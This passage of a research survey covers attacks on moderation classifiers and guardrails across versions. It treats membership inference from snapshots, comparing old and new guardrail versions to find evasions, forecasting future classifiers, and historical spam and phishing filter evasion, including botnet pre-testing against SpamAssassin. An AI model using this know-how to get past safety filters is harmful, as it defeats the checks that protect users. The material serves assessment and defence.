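The attacker sends the example to every snapshot and records each one's confidence. Comparing neighbouring snapshots is unreliable, because confidence keeps fluctuating for many updates after the company removes an example, sometimes by as much as it changed at the removal. The attacker therefore trains a series of surrogate models, adding and removing known examples at each step. A network learns from the surrogates' confidence records to label each snapshot as an addition, a removal or neither, using the snapshots on both sides. A final step pairs additions with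 removals so that no removal comes before its addition.

Fu and colleagues tested the attack on six small models over 60 or 80 updates. They measured how well it inferred which snapshots had each example in their training data, and its F1 scores ranged from 71 to 91. On a model that classified sentences from film reviews, it scored 91.3, compared with 77.6 for an attack that judged each snapshot separately and 57.9 for one that compared pairs of neighbouring snapshots. On larger Llama models, it scored between 84 and 95.

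These scores are inflated because every test example was in the training set at some point, so an attacker who nearly always answers "in" gets a good score. On one set of questions, the attack that judged snapshots separately found almost every snapshot containing the example, but only 59% of the snapshots it picked were correct. Its F1 was still 74, against 95 for the new attack. The test also doesn't measure how often the attack wrongly concludes that a company has trained on an example the company has never seen. That error matters most to someone trying to find out whether a company knows about a particular evasion.

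The models had also memorised much of their training data. The film-review model correctly classified 99% of its training sentences but only 43% of new ones. A moderation classifier that performs almost as well on new inputs as on its training data should reveal much less.

Missing snapshots hurt the attack badly:

| Snapshots available | F1 for snapshots | F1 for whole periods |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.1 | 80.0 |
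| Half | 72.8 | 64.7 |
| A quarter | 48.5 | 36.5 |

The last column measures how well the attack recovered each unbroken period an example spent in the training set. Even a quarter of this history is about 20 snapshots, far more than outsiders have for most moderation services. If an example enters and leaves between two available snapshots, the attacker has no direct sign of it. Choosing each update's examples from a single category, as a moderation company might, lowered F1 only from 90.1 to 89.7.

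### What the defences cost

Fu and colleagues tested three defences. With label-only outputs, the model returns its decision without scores. Dropout randomly switches off a share of the network's units, here both in training and when the model answers queries. Differential privacy limits the influence of any one training example, usually by capping its effect on each training step and adding noise. Formally, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible models, training must satisfy

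$$P(\text{model from } D \text{ is in } S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{model from } D' \text{ is in } S) + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. The table shows the attack's F1 for snapshots and the model's accuracy on new inputs:

| Defence | Film reviews: attack F1 | Film reviews: accuracy | Photographs: attack F1 | Photographs: accuracy |
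|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 43% | 78.3 | 72% |
| Label-only outputs | 88.0 | 43% | 75.8 | 72% |
| Dropout, 30% | 75.4 | 40% | 73.5 | 71% |
| Dropout, 50% | 58.2 | 41% | 61.4 | 72% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 30 | 36.0 | 40% | 39.5 | 52% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 17.5 | 38% | 26.1 | 41% |

Hiding the scores did not reduce accuracy, but it barely weakened the attack. This is compatible with *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, which proves under narrower conditions that the old version adds nothing when the attacker sees only whether each version classifies an example correctly. The proof covers a single update, whereas Fu and colleagues' attacker sees dozens of versions. It also assumes that the new version does better on its own training examples than on other new examples, while the old version does equally well on both. The proof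 concerns what an attacker can learn about individual examples, but in the ten-probe test an outsider could identify the topic from decisions alone.

Dropout gave the best balance in these tests, but it is poorly suited to moderation. If the network switches off different units for each query, the same request may get different answers, and an attacker could resubmit a blocked request until it gets through.

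Differential privacy stopped most of the attack but greatly reduced accuracy on photographs. Its formal guarantee is very weak at these settings, because $e^{10}$ is about 22,000 and $e^{30}$ is about 10 trillion. The evidence for the protection therefore comes from the tests, and a better attack might overcome it. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in language models. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the differential score of a planted phrase fell from 3.94 to 0.00045, but accuracy in predicting the next word fell from about 23% to 12%.

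Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained a language model on a planted phrase, continued training it on other data, and released only the final version. This cut the phrase's score from 3.27 to 0.26. Showing only the few most likely next words also reduced leakage. Adding unrelated data and retraining from scratch did not help. The score stayed at about 3.03 even when the added data matched the original dataset in size.

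None of these measures can hide the topic of a successful moderation update from someone who probes that topic. Differential privacy protects individual examples. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that protecting all the new examples as a group would prevent the new version from improving much on the old one. If v5 has to block gambling requests that v4 allowed, anyone who sends such requests to both versions will notice the change.

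### From training data to evasions

The attacks in these studies recover training data, or at least its topic, whereas an attacker facing a moderation classifier wants to evade it. None of the experiments above used a moderation classifier or tested whether knowledge of an update helps an attacker evade one, so the claim that it would help remains an inference.

Knowing that the company has just dealt with gambling could help an attacker, who can then concentrate on that topic and look for wordings that the new examples failed to cover. The company may also have little experience with the topic, and the update might have been a hurried response to a complaint.

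But the comparison may mostly reveal weaknesses that no longer exist. Sangfor's v4 handled gambling requests almost perfectly, so an attacker who focused on gambling because of the comparison would be targeting an area where the guardrail had just become strong. Its remaining weakness was against requests disguised in mathematical symbols, which an attacker could have found by testing v4 alone.

Inputs whose scores fell are probably more useful for attacking the new version, because it is more likely to allow them. Rising scores point to inputs that the company has decided to block. When Anthropic loosened its biology classifier in August 2026, most of the newly allowed requests were presumably harmless, but any harmful one would evade the new version, and an attacker could find it directly by comparing the two versions.

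A weakness fixed in a new version still affects anyone running the old one. Attackers on ordinary software compare programs before and after a security patch to find the flaw, then target unpatched machines. The same could happen with downloaded guardrails, classifiers inside phone apps, and services pinned to an old snapshot. In the ten-probe example, the two forbidden gambling requests still get past every service that uses v4, and attackers can learn where to look by comparing v4 with v5.

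An assessor can test this by giving three attackers the same number of queries to v5. The first knows nothing about the update, the second knows only its topic, which release notes may reveal, and the third knows the topic and can also query v4. Suppose they succeed on 20%, 23% and 24% of requests, respectively. Knowing the topic then raises the success rate by 3 percentage points, and access to v4 adds only 1 more. If anyone still runs v4, the assessor should repeat the test with v4 as the target and v5 as the extra source, and report the two results separately.

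## Testing whether the next version can be predicted

An attacker who could predict v6 of a classifier could prepare evasions while v5 was still running and use them on the day v6 was released. Correctly predicting v6's parameters (its weights and threshold) would let the attacker run v6 before the company did. Predicting only its decisions on particular inputs would be enough to learn which of 50 prepared evasions would still work. Predicting only the topic of the update would show the attacker which evasions to use soon, but not what v6 would block.

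These predictions also require different kinds of access. An attacker needs the weights of several old versions to forecast parameters. Recorded scores or decisions may be enough to forecast decisions, and release notes and security news may be enough to guess a topic.

### The "no change" baseline

Suppose a filter's weight on one feature was 0.2 in v1, 0.4 in v2 and 0.6 in v3. Continuing the trend gives a forecast of 0.8 for v4, while assuming no change gives 0.6. If the weight is actually 0.8, the trend forecast is exactly right and the no-change forecast is off by 0.2. If it is 0.5, the trend forecast is off by 0.3 and the no-change forecast by only 0.1. The trend forecast is closer whenever the new weight is above 0.7.

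A forecast of the next version's decisions has to be more accurate than assuming no change, because an attacker can already make that assumption by testing evasions on the latest version available. If 97% of decisions stay the same after an update, even a forecast that gets 95% of them right is less accurate than assuming no change.

A more accurate forecast of the weight doesn't always matter. Suppose the filter blocks messages whose weights add up to more than 3, and a message's other features contribute 2.3. With a weight of 0.6 in v3, the message totals 2.9 and gets through. The forecast weight of 0.8 for v4 would bring the total to 3.1, so an attacker who trusts the forecast discards the message. This avoids a blocked query if the weight does rise to 0.8, but discards a working evasion if it falls to 0.5. If the other features contributed only 1, the message would get through in every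 case. An assessor should therefore score forecasts on decisions as well as weights, and preferably on evasions.

### Treating weights as a time series

Kumagai and Iwata (2016), in *Learning Future Classifiers without Additional Data*, developed a method for defenders who cannot update their classifiers, such as people running antivirus software on computers without an internet connection. It starts with a separate classifier for each period $t$, of the same kind as the toy spam filter:

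$$p(y=1 \mid x, w_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w_t^\top x}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of an input's features, $w_t$ holds the weights for that period, and $y=1$ means that the input belongs to the category in question, such as spam. The method then models the weights as a time series:

$$w_t = A_0 + A_1 w_{t-1} + \dots + A_m w_{t-m} + \text{noise}$$

$A_0$ is a constant drift, and $A_1$ to $A_m$ determine how much each of the last $m$ periods counts. Each weight depends only on its own past values. In the example above, $m=1$, $A_1=1$ and $A_0=0.2$ give the forecast of 0.8. Setting $A_0=0$ instead gives the "no change" forecast.

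Kumagai and Iwata's two-step algorithm first finds the weights for every period, then fits the time series to them as if they were exact. Their one-step algorithm fits both together, which works better when each period has little data because errors in individual weights affect the trend less.

They tested the method on two artificial datasets in which two groups of points rotate around a circle, by 9 degrees per period in one dataset and 90 degrees in the other. They also tested it on real electricity-market records in two-week periods and real chess results in batches of 20 games. For each dataset, they trained on the earlier periods and tested on the next ten. The table shows the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

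| Data | Two-step forecast | One-step forecast | Latest period only ("no change") | All past data, no forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rotation | 0.942 | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.512 |
| Fast rotation | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.459 | 0.400 |
| Electricity | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.898 | 0.915 |
| Chess | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.850 |

Forecasting helped enormously on the fast rotation, which repeats every four periods, so the earlier data already contained the whole pattern. On the real data, it beat "no change" by only 0.027 and 0.018. For chess, a classifier trained on all past games did about as well without forecasting, and the forecast's advantage faded after the first four test periods.

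### Trends that bend

A linear time series is a strong assumption. Spammers have used words like "free" for years, whereas the name of a celebrity may be a sign of spam for only a few weeks. In 2017, Kumagai and Iwata, in *Learning Non-Linear Dynamics of Decision Boundaries for Maintaining Classification Performance*, let each weight follow its own smooth curve. They used a Gaussian process, a model that assumes the weights at nearby times are similar. For feature $d$, the relation between the weights at times $t$ and $t'$ is

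$$k_d(t,t') = \beta_d^2 \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_d^2 |t-t'|^2\right) + \gamma_d^2$$

The method learns $\alpha_d$, $\beta_d$ and $\gamma_d$ from the data. If $\alpha_d$ is zero, the weight never changes. The larger $\alpha_d$ is, the faster old values lose relevance. The forecast combines the past weights and has a variance that usually grows with distance from the last observation. When the variance is large, the classifier's scores move towards 0.5. Far into the future, the forecast levels off instead of continuing the latest trend.

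| Data | 2017 method | 2016 method | Latest period only ("no change") | All past data, no forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.956 | 0.907 | 0.915 | 0.930 |
| Electricity | 0.921 | 0.926 | 0.903 | 0.916 |
| News popularity | 0.705 | 0.533 | 0.622 | 0.630 |
| Blog comments | 0.838 | 0.827 | 0.754 | 0.827 |

The spam data, 14,623 emails grouped into two-week periods, are the closest to content moderation. The 2017 method ranked 4.4% of pairs wrongly, compared with 8.5% for "no change". Some of the legitimate mail came from a second collection, so the drift may not be entirely natural. The 2016 method did worse than "no change" on spam, which shows that assuming the wrong kind of trend can be worse than assuming none. On news popularity it was barely better than guessing, even though the researchers used the test results to choose its number of past periods.

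### What an attacker with old classifiers lacks

Both methods learn from labelled examples collected in every period. An attacker who has only the old classifiers can still run the second step of the two-step algorithm, which needs only the fitted weights. On the electricity data, the two-step forecast was as good as the one-step forecast, so the missing examples might not matter much if the company trained each version on plenty of data. The 2017 method also uses the uncertainty of each past weight, which an attacker could not calculate from the weights alone.

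Most attackers would also have too few versions. With $m=3$, which Kumagai and Iwata used for real data in 2016, each weight has four coefficients, and an attacker needs at least seven versions to determine them from the weights alone. Kumagai and Iwata had 29 periods of electricity data and 15 of chess. With $m=1$, three versions are enough, but almost any three numbers would fit perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the trend will continue.

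Kumagai and Iwata measured how well a defender's forecast classifies future data, but an attacker needs to predict what the company's next version will do, including its mistakes. If spammers adopt new words in June and the company doesn't retrain until September, a good forecast of the ideal June filter will be wrong about the filter in use. A forecast can therefore have an excellent AUC on future data without predicting where the company's filter fails.

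### Extrapolating neural networks

The weights of two neural networks may not be comparable. Swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, reorders the weights without changing the function the network computes. Separately trained networks can therefore behave alike but have very different weights, in which case subtracting one set from the other gives no meaningful trend.

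Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested extrapolation on models with up to 770 million parameters, using news, scientific papers, satellite images and yearbook photos. For versions one period apart, their basic method was

$$\tilde\theta_{\text{next}} = \theta_t + \alpha\,(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

where $\theta_t$ holds the latest weights and $\alpha$ sets how far to continue in the direction of the last change. None of their methods consistently beat the latest model. On news summaries, they even used future data to find the best $\alpha$, something no attacker could do. It was often below 1 and sometimes negative, so going back towards the previous version could work better than following the trend.

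Extrapolation worked better when each version's training started from the previous version's weights. When versions were trained separately from the same pretrained model, the weights did not change in a consistent direction from one version to the next. Sangfor apparently retrains its guardrail from the same base model every time, so its weights would probably be hard to extrapolate too.

Weight forecasting can work on large models when the drift is regular. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, keep most of the model fixed and write the update at time $t$ as

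$$\Delta W(t) = B\,F_t\,A, \qquad F_t = \exp(tW)$$

$B$ and $A$ are the same in every period, so the method only has to forecast the small matrix $F_t$. How $F_t$ changes depends on a learned matrix $W$. On a pattern that rotated by 18 degrees per period, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 periods misclassified 0.9% of points in the next five, compared with 12.7% for a model trained on the latest period alone. Cai and colleagues also tested an earlier method, from *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (2022), on a smaller network. Its error was 21.4%, compared with 12.7% when that network was trained on the latest period alone.

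The results on real text were much weaker. On news headlines from later years, the new method's error rate with the 8-billion-parameter model was 19.0%, compared with 19.5% for a model fine-tuned on each year in turn. On titles of scientific papers, the method was worse, at 42.6% compared with 41.8%. The method learns $B$ and $A$ from labelled data for all periods together, so an attacker could not simply apply it to old versions that a company had trained separately.

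### Predicting decisions

An attacker can avoid the problem of incomparable weights by predicting decisions instead. If an input scored 0.31, 0.36 and 0.41 in three versions, the trend gives 0.46 for the next, which is still below a threshold of 0.5. This method needs only black-box access, but it works only if the company hasn't changed what the scores mean.

"No change" is especially hard to beat here, because most decisions survive an update. Researchers call the share that do not survive predictive churn:

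$$C(h_A,h_B) = \frac{\text{inputs on which } h_A \text{ and } h_B \text{ decide differently}}{\text{all test inputs}}$$

The accuracies of two versions only loosely constrain the churn between them. If the old version $h_A$ is right 90% of the time and the new version $h_B$ 91%, churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which decisions would change when a model was updated. They trained several copies of the old model and flagged every test input on which the copies disagreed. Then they simulated updates on census, credit and mortgage data. The flagged inputs accounted for 73% to 91% of the decisions that changed when the update added 5% of the training data, and 44% to 68% when it doubled the data.

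With standard networks, the small updates changed 0.7% to 2.9% of decisions, so predicting "no change" for every input would have been right at least 97% of the time. The published rates imply that fewer than half of the flagged inputs changed in these updates, so predicting a change for every flagged input would have produced more mistakes than predicting no changes at all. The estimate for flagged inputs is approximate because the figures for one of the larger updates are inconsistent.

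The flags could still help an attacker decide which evasions to keep, since an evasion that works on every copy is probably more likely to work on the next version. But training the copies requires data like the company's. The test inputs were also ordinary records, not altered to fool a classifier. Retraining alone can stop many evasions, as it did with Magika.

The same chatbot model may also answer a request once and refuse it the next time. When Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 a Wikipedia article on anti-abortion movements 100 times, it refused 75 times. An assessor has to repeat such requests on each version to avoid mistaking random variation for a predictable change between versions.

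### Predicting the topic of an update

Companies base some updates on public sources. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guardrail that searches for new research on jailbreaks at a set interval, such as weekly or monthly, and adds it to a knowledge base. Anyone reading the same papers would know roughly what the guardrail would add next. Sangfor also uses published attacks, but outsiders can't see the customer reports and internal exercises behind its other updates.

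Published attacks existed for all three attack techniques behind the Sangfor updates described earlier. An outsider who listed every published jailbreak would have included them, but the list would have been too long to help much in predicting which technique would prompt the next update. Ming and colleagues found no public benchmark for the three harmful topics.

An assessor should therefore limit the length of the list. For example, an outsider could name three topics before each release, and the assessor could count how often the update deals with one of them. A reasonable baseline is to name the topics that have prompted the most updates so far, since "no change" has no exact equivalent here.

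### When updates are predictable

Steady drift is the easiest case. The F1 scores that Ming and colleagues report for requests disguised in mathematical symbols rose slowly for several versions, until v6 dealt with those requests directly. The forecasts below add the latest change in the score to the latest score:

| Version | Actual F1 | Forecast | Forecast error | "No change" error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
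| v2 | 62.9 | 56.9 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| v3 | 64.7 | 68.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| v4 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| v5 | 68.7 | 68.5 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| v6 | 97.0 | 70.7 | 26.3 | 28.3 |

The forecast was almost perfect for v4 and v5, when the company was working on gambling and role-play. It failed for v6, the version that mattered most to anyone using this disguise. For role-play attacks, the same calculation is less accurate than assuming no change in three of four updates, so its accuracy for v4 and v5 may be partly luck.

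A fixed retraining recipe also makes an update more predictable, because an outsider who knows the recipe and has similar data can train an approximation of the next version. Secret random choices prevent an exact copy, and a company can add more of them, for instance by picking each release at random from a pool of possible replacements. But in experiments by Watson-Daniels and colleagues, retrained copies of a standard network disagreed on only 2% to 5% of ordinary inputs, so secret randomness hides a classifier's weights much better than its decisions on those inputs.

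New attacks and policy decisions are harder to foresee because they come from outside the classifier. In early September 2025, the share of abortion-related articles that GPT-5 refused to repeat jumped from 0% to 20%, with no sign of the change in its earlier refusals. Dai and colleagues note that Texas was passing a law on abortion medication that week, but they can only speculate about a connection. GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic rose about a week later, so the change in GPT-5 might have served as a warning. But when GPT-4.1 began refusing more material about Israel that August, GPT-5's refusals did not rise afterward.

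### History compared with the current state

Even when future versions are partly predictable, the latest version may already contain all the useful information from earlier ones. Hofmann and Mäder tested this idea on small networks during training in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning better than its current state?* (October 2026). They recorded 42 training histories and measured how well each network learned a new task in 100 further training steps. Adding a summary of the history to detailed measurements of the current network made prediction errors 21% larger. The test set had only six histories, and the 90% interval ran from 92% larger to 8% smaller. This rules out the 10% improvement the researchers had set as their target, but not a smaller one.

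In a second experiment, Hofmann and Mäder predicted the final error of 1,560 training runs of up to 240 passes through the data. After 12 passes, predictions from a model that used the run's history had 30% less forecast error than predictions that the error would stay at its current level. After 48 passes, there was no clear difference. They suggest that history helps only while the current state is still a poor predictor of the outcome, but they formed this interpretation after seeing the results.

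The setting differs from a version history in three important ways. All the states came from single training runs, so no staff chose new data or changed a policy between them. The researchers predicted how well a network would learn, not which inputs it would block. They could also measure everything about the current network, whereas an attacker may see only "allow" or "block" from the version now running. Old versions with open weights could therefore be more useful to that attacker than these results suggest.

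### Running the test

No published study appears to forecast the next version of a moderation classifier, or a chatbot's next refusals, and check the forecast against the real update. The 2017 spam experiment comes closest, but it measured accuracy on future email, not agreement with a filter that a company later deployed.

A company can run the missing test on its own past versions. Given v1 to v6, the assessor forecasts v3 from v1 and v2, then v4 from v1 to v3, and so on, and compares each forecast with a prediction of no change. The assessor must choose every setting using only the versions before the one being forecast. Madaan and colleagues do this by finding the $\alpha$ that would have worked best for the current version and using it for the next.

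Six versions allow only four such forecasts. A method with even odds of beating "no change" each time would win all four once in 16 tries. Adding test inputs makes each comparison more precise but doesn't add updates to forecast. With so few, the assessor should report each one separately, because an average could hide a single large failure like the one for Sangfor's v6.

The assessor should then test whether the forecast helps with evasion. Suppose an attacker prepares two evasions for each of 500 requests, one using v5 and the other using a forecast of v6, with the same computing power for each set. The attacker submits each evasion once when v6 is released. If 150 of the v5 set and 165 of the forecast set work, the success rate is 3 percentage points higher with the forecast. If 60 requests succeeded only with the forecast and 45 only with v5, the 95% confidence interval for that difference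 runs from about −1 to 7 points, so the forecast may not have helped.

The comparison should also include an attacker who prepares evasions against v1 to v5 together, without forecasting v6. If that attacker does as well as the one who uses a forecast, predicting v6 has not helped, though having the old versions may have.

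## Checking the tests against filters whose versions were public

Anyone could download each version of the spam filter SpamAssassin, and Google shipped its phishing filter to everyone who used Chrome. Attackers therefore had white-box access to both for years. Researchers have measured how spam changed after SpamAssassin published new rules, and how much phishing Chrome's filter caught. Their results give some idea of whether real attackers do what laboratory tests show they could.

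### One public rule, followed for a year

SpamAssassin works much like the toy spam filter, with rules in place of words. Each rule has a score and looks for a pattern in a message, such as a deliberate misspelling of "Viagra". The filter adds up the scores of the rules that match and by default marks the message as spam if the total passes 5. The developers work in public, so outsiders can read a new rule as soon as it enters the code, often months before a release includes it.

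Contributors disagreed about whether this was wise. On SpamAssassin's wiki page *Rules Project*, Loren Wilton wrote, without giving data, that a rule loses about 80% of its effectiveness, usually within 16 hours, once someone posts it to the users' mailing list. Wilton found this strange because the same rules were already free to download, which seemed to do them no harm. People may have posted rules when the matching spam was at its peak, in which case the rules would soon have matched less even if no spammer read the list. That would also explain why some rules recovered a few months later, as Wilton noticed. It wouldn't explain why, according to Wilton, rules kept working when people discussed them in detail without posting them.

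Justin Mason, one of the developers, answered a similar worry in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) with a graph of one rule's matches over time. The rule looked for one format of MIME boundary, the line of text that separates the parts of an email, and had matched 17.5% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail. It entered the public code on 16 May 2004 and came out in a release in mid-September. Mason counted its matches in two-hour windows from January 2004 to May 2005. The rule stayed about equally effective during the four months when only people who read the code could see it. It declined slowly after the release, and a year after becoming public it still caught a good portion of spam.

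Mason picked this rule to show that very successful rules can last, so it is weak evidence about typical rules. There was also no secret rule to compare it with, so publication might have caused the slow decline, or spammers might have been gradually replacing the program that produced this format for unrelated reasons.

### Which techniques died out

For *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, Pu and Webb (2006) ran one release of SpamAssassin on an archive with an average of 38,889 spam messages a month and tracked how often each of hundreds of rules matched. They called a technique extinct if its share of spam fell to zero or nearly zero, and co-existing if it persisted until the end of the study. They called the remaining techniques, which fluctuated a lot or mixed the two patterns, complex.

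Irwin and Friedman repeated the study in *Spam Construction Trends*, using 169,274 messages from July 2003 to August 2007. About 60% came from one person's mail server and the rest from a service for about 3,000 school users.

| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 236 rules (48%) | 316 rules (51%) |
| Co-existing | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Complex | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

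Both studies classed about half the techniques as extinct, but the agreement may be partly a coincidence. Pu and Webb had not published their method of sorting the rules, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own. They counted a technique as extinct if it didn't fluctuate much and was missing from the final month, or if it never appeared at all. They had only 3,385 messages a month on average, and a technique used in one of every 2,000 spam messages would be missing from a month that size 18% of the time by chance. They also used a newer release, which had kept only 383 of the previous series' 795 rules.

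"Extinct" here means that the rule stopped matching. The spammers may have dropped the technique or changed it just enough to escape the rule, but the result is the same for the filter's operator.

Neither set of counts shows whether a technique declined because a filter had started to detect it. Pu and Webb thought this was why messages that hid words with HTML code gradually became less common from the end of 2003. But the first SpamAssassin release with rules against this technique came out in 2004, so it could not have started the decline, though other filters might have.

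### Six releases and twelve years of spam

Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues took release dates into account in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010). They ran six releases of SpamAssassin, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages that had arrived at trap addresses between 1998 and 2010. They switched off rules that needed outside information, such as blacklists of senders, because they could not recreate the old lists. The design resembles the source-by-target table for evasions, with years of spam in place of source versions.

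The rules in each release worked best against spam from around the time of that release, and then matched less and less of the spam that came later. The newest release was the only exception, probably because it was too recent for a decline to show. Calais Guerra and colleagues concluded that spammers notice when a filter detects a technique and start to drop it.

The way developers choose rules could produce much the same pattern. They write rules for the spam they have just seen and keep the ones that match a lot of it. If spam changes for any reason, those rules will match less of it later, even if no spammer has read them. The January 2007 release detected more than 65% of the spam from 2006, the highest share of the six, but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Its developers had worked from the 2006 spam, so some decline was to be expected. To measure how much publishing the rules added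 to the decline, researchers would have needed a second filter, built from the same spam, whose rules no outsider had seen.

The results for single techniques suggest that survival depended partly on what a rule detected:

| Technique | Year of the rule's release | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
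| Fake Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer named like a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

The first three techniques were easy to give up. A spammer whose software wrote invalid dates needed only a corrected version. Spammers who sent their mail from hijacked home computers could not easily hide where it came from, and people selling drugs want to mention the drugs. The illegal characters don't fit this explanation, since a spammer could have left them out. The researchers also picked these examples from the two extremes because they had changed so much. Most techniques became somewhat rarer after a release began to detect them.

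Calais Guerra and colleagues also grouped the messages by which of the six releases caught them. One group got past nearly all the releases before 2007, but the 2007 release caught more than 99% of it. In 2010 this group still made up almost half of all spam. Another 20% was "classical" spam, and even the 2002 release had caught more than half of that. If the average detection rates for these groups also held in 2010, the 2007 release was catching about two-thirds of new spam after anyone had been able to study it for three years.

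Spammers may have returned to some old techniques once the filter stopped checking for them. The 2009 release dropped 253 rules and added 92. In 2010, the share of spam that the 2007 release detected best began to grow again, and Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had noticed the missing rules, which anyone could have found by comparing the two lists. This would be a real case of attackers using the difference between two versions, but the only evidence is the timing.

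Smaller studies also found that little changed overall. Calais Guerra and colleagues cite Sullivan (2004), who analysed 2,500 spam messages and concluded that spam evolves slowly. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), an undergraduate project, found that SpamAssassin's effectiveness had barely changed in two years, although both the filter and the spam had evolved. This could be because spammers ignored the filter, or because both sides adapted at about the same rate.

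### A botnet with its own copy of the filter

At least one large spam operation systematically used its access to the filter. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, draws on data they obtained in August 2010 from 16 servers of the Cutwail botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals rented to send spam. At its peak in May 2009, Cutwail sent an estimated 46.5% of the world's spam. Each server that controlled the hijacked computers had a copy of SpamAssassin. When a customer wrote a message, the system tested it on that copy, and the customer could revise the message until it passed.

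Once the operators had built the check into their software, every customer could tailor messages to a public filter without understanding it or even knowing which filter it was. The results from the trap addresses are also harder to interpret because a few programs, including Cutwail, sent most of the world's spam. When a technique disappeared, one programmer may have dropped it rather than thousands of spammers separately.

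Cutwail's own records cover 1.7 trillion attempted messages, of which mail servers accepted 30.3%. Invalid addresses caused 53.3% of the failures and blacklists of senders caused 16.9%. Servers reported identifying the content as spam in only about 3.5% of cases. This could mean that content filters mattered little, or that testing messages in advance worked well. The records don't show which accepted messages were later moved to a spam folder, so filters probably stopped a larger share.

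Within three hours of coming online, 46% of the hijacked computers were on at least one of the blacklists that Cutwail checked, and within six hours about 75% were. A spammer who had refined a message until it passed SpamAssassin still had to send it from computers, most of which would be blacklisted within hours and then be of little use.

### What researchers recovered from Chrome's filter

Chrome's phishing filter checks web pages on the user's own device. When the filter finds a page suspicious, the browser asks Google's servers, which make the final decision. Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, extracted the filter from the browser, which had over a billion users at the time. It turned out to be a larger relative of the toy spam filter:

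$$z = W_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{2130} W_i \prod_{j} V_{i,j}$$

$W_i$ is the weight of rule $i$, and $V_{i,j}$ is the value, from 0 to 1, of the $j$-th feature in that rule. A feature might be a word on the page or part of the page's address. Because the formula multiplies the values of a rule's features, the rule counts only if all its features are present. The filter converted $z$ to a score the same way the toy filter did and flagged pages that scored 0.5 or more.

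Google had hidden the names of the 1,009 features by hashing them, replacing each with a code that nobody can turn back into the original. But anyone can hash a guess and see whether the code matches, and many of the features were ordinary words and web domains. Liang and colleagues identified 81% of them, most within about a day. (Gmail's later file-type classifier avoids this weakness by using a secret key.) With the identified features, they could read 1,807 of the 2,130 rules (84.8%) in full and another 196 in part. They took 100 recent phishing pages and altered every one so that it passed. The score of one page that imitated a bank fell from 0.9986 to 0.2784.

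Google later added a second component, a neural network that analyzes an image of the page. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, collected 135 real phishing pages that this component detected and found an altered version of each that it missed. Preparing an altered page took an average of 10.7 minutes on an ordinary laptop processor. The altered pages still looked much like the originals. When 23 computer science students searched for signs of tampering, they correctly located some in 34% of the altered pages but also reported tampering in 33% of the unaltered ones.

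The approach from 2016 still worked against the older component seven years later, even though Google had changed its model and threshold several times. As with GPT-3.5, an approach can keep working after the particular evasions made with it have stopped working.

Miao and colleagues also tried two simple defences. After they retrained the network on 50 of the altered pages, it detected all of the other 85. Smoothing the picture before it was given to the network restored detection of 92 of the 135 pages. Neither test included an attacker who adapted to the defence.

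### How much protection Chrome's filter gave

Both of these studies show what a skilled attacker could do, whereas Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, measured how the filter performed on phishing pages already in circulation. Between 2019 and 2023 they tested six versions of the older component, each on 100 new pages from PhishTank, a public list. Every version missed most of the pages. The exact rates are uncertain, because for May 2020 the paper gives a detection rate of 14% in one place and a miss rate of 96% in another. It also reports a 14% detection rate for the final version. These results are roughly consistent with the 2023 study, in which only 20 of 135 pages (15%) needed any changes to get past the older component.

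In a test on 300 phishing pages, the filter never classified 34% of them. Pourmohamad and colleagues' breakdown of the causes suggests that most of these failures were technical faults, although they describe them as real attackers bypassing the filter. The model had failed to load for 37% of the unclassified pages, there was a problem with capturing or reloading the page for 22%, and another part of the filter had failed to load for 7%. Only 11% of the unclassified pages, or about 4% of all the pages in the test, involved a time limit that an attacker could exploit by making a page slow to analyse, and even those pages may simply have been slow.

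The researchers also put up harmless imitations of phishing sites to see whether a detection in one person's browser would get a site onto the blocklist that protects everyone else. In May 2020 this almost never happened. Google blocked one of the 175 sites that nobody had reported, compared with 310 of the 315 sites that the researchers reported themselves. Google agreed with the findings and worked on the system, and by April 2023 the results for unreported sites were better:

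| Unreported sites, April 2023 | Blocked within seven days |
|---|---|
| Login pages, visible to everyone | 57 of 105 |
| Login pages that hid from automated checks | 4 of 70 |
| Pages without an immediate login form | 0 of 70 |

Google blocked none of the sites in the first half hour and about 10% in the first hour. According to earlier research that Pourmohamad and colleagues cite, 75% of victims visit a phishing page before it is added to a blocklist.

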